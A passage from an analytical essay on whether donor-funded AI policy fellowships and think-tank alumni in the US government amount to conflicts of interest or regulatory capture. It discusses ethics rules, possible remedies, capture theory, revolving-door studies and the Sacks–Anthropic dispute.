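Three links separate the official from Anthropic in each case, but the source of pay differs. Horizon's donors pay for the work in the Senate, whereas taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work at the White House. Open Philanthropy had provided most of the funding for the think tank he came from, so he was tied to the donor by a past job and perhaps by the prospect of returning to it.

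The Horizon arrangement is more worrying if we consider only pay, but Buchanan had far more power. A small bias in a senior White House adviser could do more damage than a large bias in a fellow whose drafts go through several senior aides. Neither case shows that anyone broke a rule.

In both cases, the executive branch rules don't cover the financial interests of the employer's donors. Section 208 treats an employer's financial interests as the official's own, presumably because employees depend on their employer, but an employer may depend just as heavily on a donor. A practical reason for leaving donors out is that Georgetown has thousands of them, and a professor on loan to the government can't be expected to know what shares they all own.

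CSET was unusual because one donor had provided nearly all its money and his investment in Anthropic was public knowledge. A rule could cover such cases without affecting ordinary professors. It might apply only to donors who gave more than a quarter of the budget of the official's centre or fellowship programme, and only to investments the official knew about. The official would have to seek a waiver before working on a contract with a company in which such a donor had a large stake.

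Even that rule would miss a donor who had no investments but strong views. Much of the criticism of Open Philanthropy is really about its concern with catastrophic risks, and a wish for stricter AI laws isn't a financial interest. Nor does an official have a conflict just by agreeing with a donor. (Whether many such officials together could amount to capture is a wider question.)

The rules for officials also don't cover people who advise the government from outside. In September 2023, while he was running RAND, Matheny joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees connected with Anthropic. He also recommended to Congress that it require licences for advanced AI. RAND told Politico that it had reviewed his role for conflicts and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee". RAND could decide this for itself, whereas if he had still been at the White House, ethics officials would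 have had to consider whether section 208 applied to the trusteeship.

### What would the remedies cost?

Disclosure would lose the government the least expertise, because hardly any experts would turn down a post over it. POGO wants the House to adopt the Senate's reports and both chambers to put them online. For Horizon's fellows, the forms would be useful only if they also named the sponsor's largest donors. Agencies could publish their IPA agreements in the same way. Some donors who prefer to stay anonymous might stop giving, which would mean fewer fellows. Disclosure also reveals a conflict without removing it, and it works only if offices file the forms.

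Recusal does more harm the more work an official has to give up. An agency loses almost nothing if someone from Georgetown stays out of decisions about Georgetown's grants. If Buchanan had been obliged to avoid everything that might affect Anthropic's business, he could hardly have worked on AI policy at all, and the White House would have lost the expertise it had brought him in for. An agency could instead keep officials away from contracts with a particular company, or tests of its models, while letting them work on general rules. Even then, a team as small as the government's AI testing centre might be unable to run a test if its only specialist in biological risks had to sit out. Existing rules let an agency authorise someone to take part despite a conflict if it needs them badly enough.

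With public funding, donors would no longer pay these salaries. Congress could easily afford the salaries of a Horizon class, but it has been reluctant to pay for staff. POGO cites Brookings figures showing that House offices had 3,040 fewer staff in 2015 than in 1979. If Congress banned outside pay without replacing the money, many offices would go without a technologist. Public money might not satisfy the critics. The government covered Buchanan's salary, and the Examiner still presented his hiring as a possible conflict of interest.

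Pooling gifts from many donors helps only if no single donor provides most of the money. Suppose Horizon had accepted no more than a quarter of its 2023 income from any one donor. To keep the whole $11.8 million from Good Ventures, it would have had to raise $35.4 million elsewhere. If it had raised $3 million elsewhere, it could have kept only $1 million of the gift. The $4 million total would have just about paid the salaries of 35 fellows, with nothing left to train them or run the programme. If the cap tightened over several years, Horizon would lose fewer fellows because it would have time to find other donors.

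Limiting the subjects fellows can work on could waste the most expertise. If fellows had to avoid every issue in which Open Philanthropy has a policy interest, Horizon's AI fellows couldn't work on AI. A senator might still welcome a clever extra member of staff, but the programme would no longer serve its purpose.

A ban on drafting bills would restrict fellows' work much less, since few of the TechCongress fellows in Shorr's evaluation had worked on any. But it would be easy to get around, since a fellow who briefs a senator before a vote may affect a bill more than the person who writes the amendment. Limits tied to particular companies would fit the financial conflict better. Under them, a fellow could work on AI licensing in general but not on, say, an inquiry into Anthropic.

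As another safeguard, POGO talks to its fellows only about pay and other employment matters while they are in Congress. This requires nothing of host offices. If Horizon copied this rule exactly, it would have to stop offering fellows professional support during their placements, which people new to government may need. It could keep that support and still bar its large donors from discussing a fellow's work with the fellow until the placement ends.

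## What evidence would show that placements amount to capture?

A group captures a government when its actions lastingly divert policy away from the public interest and towards its own. This can happen without any official breaking an ethics rule. Critics of AI policy placements can draw on more than 50 years of theory about how capture happens, but that theory also makes capture hard to prove.

### Where the theory comes from

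The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. According to Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people have linked the article with the idea ever since.

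Stigler thought that industries wanted four things from the state: subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, and price fixing. An industry often prefers limits on new competitors over cash, because a subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, hadn't let any new major airline start since 1938.

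He also looked at the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to them. States set higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways ran longer routes and so faced less competition from trucks, and where roads were better. The link with railway routes suggests that the railways had some influence. But better roads can bear heavier trucks, so states that set limits only to protect their roads would have produced part of the same pattern.

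Stigler believed that researchers could work out a law's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this, because almost any rule benefits somebody and a researcher who looks for winners will find them. They say that anyone who claims capture should do three things:

- Say what the public interest is in this case, clearly enough for others to dispute it.
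- Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards a special interest.
- Show that the special interest acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Carpenter and Moss also require the diversion to be consistent or repeated, so a single bad decision isn't enough. They think Stigler's airline board probably comes closer to meeting the standard than any other American case, but they say that even there, proof that airlines caused the policy is "elusive".

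The public interest is difficult to define. Engstrom (2013) points out that every claim of capture depends on a counterfactual, the policy that would have served the public. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that the laws Congress passes could stand in for the public interest. That works fairly well for the chip export controls, which rest on an existing law, but it helps little with a proposal to license AI models, because the dispute is about what the law should be.

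Democracy Journal (2015) warns that charges of capture can be disguised accusations of bad faith, which distract people from whether a policy is good. It also argues that disagreement about the public interest is normal in a democracy and is no reason to stop asking about capture.

Capture theory is about industries, but it may also apply to a donor or a think tank. Stigler allowed for an "other group of like-minded people", and Carpenter and Moss mention unions and activists. However, Carpenter and Moss also say that the group must knowingly push policy away from the public interest. Open Philanthropy says it is trying to protect the public from catastrophe. If it means this, its influence doesn't count as capture under the strict definition, even if the policies it favours do great harm. That seems too generous to sincere donors. A fairer test would be whether the donor deliberately moved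 policy and whether the public ended up worse off.

### Cultural capture

Officials can come to share an industry's outlook without a bribe or a job offer. James Kwak calls this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), which tries to explain why American regulators were so easy on banks before 2007. He describes three mechanisms:

- **Identity.** People trust members of their own group more. Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than other trainees, even though the army had put the platoons together at random.
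- **Status.** People defer to those they look up to, even for poor reasons. In one experiment, players offered more money to people whom the researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random.
- **Relationships.** People are more likely to adopt the views of those they know socially.

Kwak describes a visit to a large financial company in 2010 by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection bureau. A company executive introduced himself to an employee of a bank regulator, whom he mistook for one of the bureau's staff. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

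All three mechanisms could easily operate in AI policy, where many people have been through the same few fellowships and some have hired former colleagues. A former CSET analyst may trust a CSET memo more than an equally good one from a civil rights group she has never heard of. Researchers could test this by asking officials to rate the same memo, randomly labeled as coming from CSET or from the civil rights group. If CSET's name raised the rating more among CSET alumni than among other officials, identity would be a likely reason.

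But Kwak concedes that researchers usually can't prove cultural capture decided an outcome, because people have several reasons for what they believe. He also says cultural capture isn't always capture in the strict sense. Carpenter and Moss want the same proof of deliberate action for cultural capture as for any other kind. Selection is also a rival explanation, since people who apply to work at an environmental agency probably cared about the environment already, and those who join an AI testing institute were probably already worried about AI.

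### The charges against donor-funded alumni

One charge is that alumni favour rules that protect established AI companies, whether or not they intend that protection. Licensing meant as a safety measure could entrench the leading companies, as the AI researcher Deborah Raji fears, which would limit competitors in the way Stigler described. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that well-meaning advocates can change how officials see a new subject, which gives industry lobbyists a chance to shape the resulting rules in their favour. It calls such advocates "Baptists", after the Baptists who supported bans on selling alcohol and so helped bootleggers.

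Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* contains some material critics could cite. In April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy gave RAND a grant for research on AI risks, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott, who had worked with Matheny at the White House, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that he made this request because the proposal wasn't final, and that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also urged Congress to require licences. In 2016 he had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company.

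The other charge is that alumni draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as bias, job loss and invasions of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Politico that people in Washington feel they get "one shot" at technology law before Congress loses interest. If Congress uses that chance on catastrophic risks, companies may escape rules on the products they already sell. RAND replied that analysts can discuss both kinds of risk at once. That is true, but analysts have little control over how long Congress stays interested, which was Venkatasubramanian's concern.

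Defenders of the alumni have two main answers. The first, made by the Washington Examiner, is that donors often back people who already agree with them. If that's true, agreement between a donor and an official is weak evidence that the donor changed the official's mind. Suppose 90% of a think tank's alumni would agree with its donor if the donor had swayed them, and 80% would agree if the donor had only picked people it liked. Finding one alumnus who agrees would then raise the odds that the donor swayed alumni, rather than just picked them, by only an eighth.

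The second answer, that large companies opposed some of the policies that alumni backed, is only partly convincing. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". RAND's researchers were therefore promoting a policy disliked by a co-founder of a company in which their donor, Moskovitz, had invested. But OpenAI's chief executive wanted licensing. The chip export controls cost Nvidia sales in China, yet Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* supports strict controls. A policy can hurt one large company and help another, so a single company's opposition doesn't disprove capture.

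*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a broader defence, arguing that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It also predicts that many other groups, including lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry, would try to sway an AI regulator. Altman's call for licences looks like an exception, though a company can support a rule both out of concern for safety and because the rule would benefit it.

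### David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a post by Clark, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), and he blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

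Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, extended the charge to safety groups. He wrote that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using its influence in California to bring in laws for the whole country (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Much of the dispute was about SB 53, a new California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. Amodei wrote that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, that the company would prefer a single federal standard, and that it hired people from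 both parties.

The exemption is a strong answer to the charge that the law keeps out start-ups, because they don't have to follow it. It doesn't rule out a benefit to Anthropic. Nolan reports that no other major AI lab backed SB 53, and a company that already publishes its safety protocols would spend less to comply than a large rival that doesn't publish them.

Anthropic campaigned for the law in public, so Sacks could easily show that it acted deliberately. In the post, he didn't show that the law made the public worse off, or that California would have rejected it without Anthropic. His accusation also has little to do with placements, because a company can lobby for a state law without having any former employees in government.

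The same standard applies to Sacks. Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry gets the government to weaken or drop rules that would have served the public. Someone could accuse Sacks, a venture capitalist in the White House, of this for opposing state AI laws, but would need to prove more than that technology investors benefit.

### What studies of the revolving door have measured

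Economists have good evidence that movement between government and private employers is worth money. The best-known studies look at quite different moves:

| Study | Direction | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanes i Vidal and colleagues | Exit | Revenue of lobbyists who used to work for a senator | 24% lower once the senator leaves office |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Exit | Patents that examiners grant to law firms that later hire them | 12.6% to 17.6% more |
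| Luechinger and Moser | Mainly entry, also exit | Share prices of companies whose people get Pentagon posts | 0.82% higher on the day |

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tests whether clients pay former Senate staff for their skill or for their contacts. When the senator a lobbyist worked for leaves office, the lobbyist loses a contact but keeps the same skill. Lobbyists' revenue fell immediately after such departures and stayed lower, and the fall was larger when the senator was more senior. Revenue also fell in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). Clients were therefore paying partly for access, but the revenue figures can't show whether that access changed any law.

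Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, observed over a million official decisions. The US patent office assigns applications roughly at random among the examiners in each technical field, so an examiner can't easily pick out the strong applications from a favourite firm. They could also allow for some examiners being generally lenient and some firms generally sending better applications.

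Examiners favoured possible employers as well as the firms that eventually hired them. They granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postcode as their future employer. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a sign that they were weaker.

Tabakovic and Wollmann call this consistent with capture but don't claim that anyone made a deal. They also warn against assuming the government should ban such moves, because the prospect of a better job may attract good examiners and make them work harder. Earlier studies of bank examiners tended to find no sign of capture. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the effects vary by agency.

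Luechinger and Moser (2012), in *The Value of the Revolving Door*, come closest to studying placements, because they look at people who enter government. They covered every Senate-confirmed Pentagon post over six presidential terms, from George H. W. Bush to Barack Obama, and found 85 links between an appointment and a listed company, involving 58 people and 72 companies. For each link they calculated:

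abnormal return = actual change in the share price − change predicted from the whole market's movement

For example, if a company's shares rise 1.5% on a day when the market's movement predicts a 0.7% rise, the abnormal return is 0.8%. The average abnormal return in the study was 0.82% on the day of the announcement, or $82 million for a company worth $10 billion. It was higher for top posts and for appointments that investors hadn't fully expected. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the test on placebo events. Shares also rose, by 0.79%, when companies hired former Pentagon officials, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

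Investors evidently expected these companies to profit, perhaps through favours or perhaps because the Pentagon would now understand their products better. Luechinger and Moser say only that the result is consistent with conflicts of interest that matter. They also cite a study that found no such effect from news about Vice President Dick Cheney, a former head of the oil services company Halliburton.

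These results may not carry over to think tanks, which have no share price and don't sell weapons to the department their staff join. A think tank is also less likely than a law firm to double an official's salary. The patent study is more relevant to officials who later join AI companies. According to the Revolving Door Project, more than 100 senior Biden officials have done so.

Researchers could try to repeat the patent study at CAISI by checking whether its testers are easier on companies that later hire them. But CAISI tests far fewer models than the patent office examines applications, and presumably doesn't assign the models to testers at random.

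### Research on capture in AI policy

In an early study of AI itself, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts about how the industry influences American policy on general-purpose AI. In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means getting officials to think about some problems and not others. They mentioned advocacy in 13, influence over academics in ten, control of information in nine, and cultural capture through status and influence over the media in seven each.

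These numbers show which channels experts worry about, not how often each one works. The experts' main fears were that capture would lead to no regulation, to weak regulation, or to regulation that overemphasised some goals. The first two are nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleged. The third is similar to the charge that catastrophic risks crowd out present harms, except that Wei and colleagues were asking about companies, not philanthropic donors. (RAND, which a philanthropic donor partly funds, posted the study on its website.)

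Later work has mostly developed the argument. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies control most of the resources. Policymakers who know they lack expertise ask the big technology companies for help, and those companies have an interest in the answer. Yew and Judge (2025), cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), argue that companies use "AI safety" itself to fight regulatory oversight.

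If capture happens because companies know more than the government does, placements could reduce it. Wei and colleagues recommend building up technical expertise in government and civil society. Remco Zwetsloot made a similar case for Horizon when he told Politico that offices need their own experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. But a fellow might protect a Senate office from a company's lobbyist while also giving it a donor's view of which risks matter. A critic would need to show that the second effect outweighed the first.

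### Do AI policy placements meet the standard?

Capture requires influence, because a group can't divert a policy that it doesn't affect. A critic who infers capture from the number of alumni in government is therefore assuming that the alumni influenced policy, just as a think tank does when it infers impact from that number. To establish capture, the critic would have to show both that the alumni had this influence and that it harmed the public.

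Three policies that people associate with donor-funded alumni or their organisations show how much of this critics have established:

| Policy | Did it leave the public worse off? | Did it suit a donor or an AI company? | Did a donor or think tank act to bring it about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, 2022 | Not shown | Partly: it cost Nvidia sales, but Anthropic later supported it | CSET alumni helped to make it, but there is no public evidence that a donor asked for it |
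| Reporting rule for powerful AI models, 2023 | Not shown | Unclear, as the burden fell on the leading companies | RAND reportedly pushed for it |
| Licences for advanced AI, proposed in 2023 | No law to judge, as Congress didn't pass one under Biden | Disputed: Altman supported licences and Clark opposed them | A RAND researcher promoted it |

The strongest evidence is of deliberate action. Open Philanthropy was open about wanting the government to take the accident risks of AI seriously, and it funded research and fellowships partly for that reason. But it is normal for donors and think tanks to try to persuade the government.

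Critics have done much less to show that the public lost out. For the chip controls, they could estimate the cost to American companies and compare it with the gain in security, though people would disagree about how to value that gain. To count as capture, the diversion also has to last. If donors had captured AI policy, they would probably have kept more of it after Trump returned to office, which ended both the CSET appointees' White House jobs and the reporting rule.

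Three kinds of evidence would make the case for capture much stronger.

One sign of capture would be officials making decisions that serve a donor's interest but contradict their own published views. Donors choose people who agree with them, so a decision that fits the views of both is weak evidence. The chip ban that Saif Khan had advised against looks a little like a case of capture, since the government imposed it while he was at the White House. But nothing public suggests that a donor wanted the ban or that Khan changed his mind to please one. A message from a donor asking for the ban would strengthen the case for capture, as would a series of cases in which alumni dropped their published views whenever a donor disagreed with them.

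Researchers could compare the advice that alumni gave with that of officials who had similar training, politics and jobs but no tie to the donor. If 60% of alumni and 40% of the others recommended licences, a study would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Horizon had placed only a little over 80 fellows by 2026, some of them at think tanks. A gap could also arise because the alumni already held these views when they were selected, so it would help to check whether the same officials behaved differently when a decision affected their donor. Nobody seems to have published either comparison for AI policy.

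Howard Lutnick, who imposed the 2026 controls on Anthropic, didn't come from these think tanks, so officials can evidently adopt licensing without being alumni.

One sign of capture would be that officials stopped meeting people who work on bias, jobs or privacy after alumni arrived. Diaries, visitor logs and witness lists would show whether this happened. The public evidence is thin and doesn't suggest that these people were completely excluded. Deborah Raji, a critic who fears that attention to catastrophic risks is crowding out present harms, attended the same closed Senate meeting in September 2023 as two Horizon fellows. Venkatasubramanian helped write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights while Buchanan was working there.

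Alumni who get government jobs don't necessarily influence decisions, so researchers should also measure what Congress spends its time on, using totals as well as shares. Suppose Congress held ten hearings on AI one year, five of them about present harms, and twenty the next year, six of them about present harms. The share about present harms would have fallen from 50% to 30%, even though the number rose by one. To show that the alumni crowded out present harms, critics would have to show that Congress would have held more than six hearings on them if the alumni hadn't been there.
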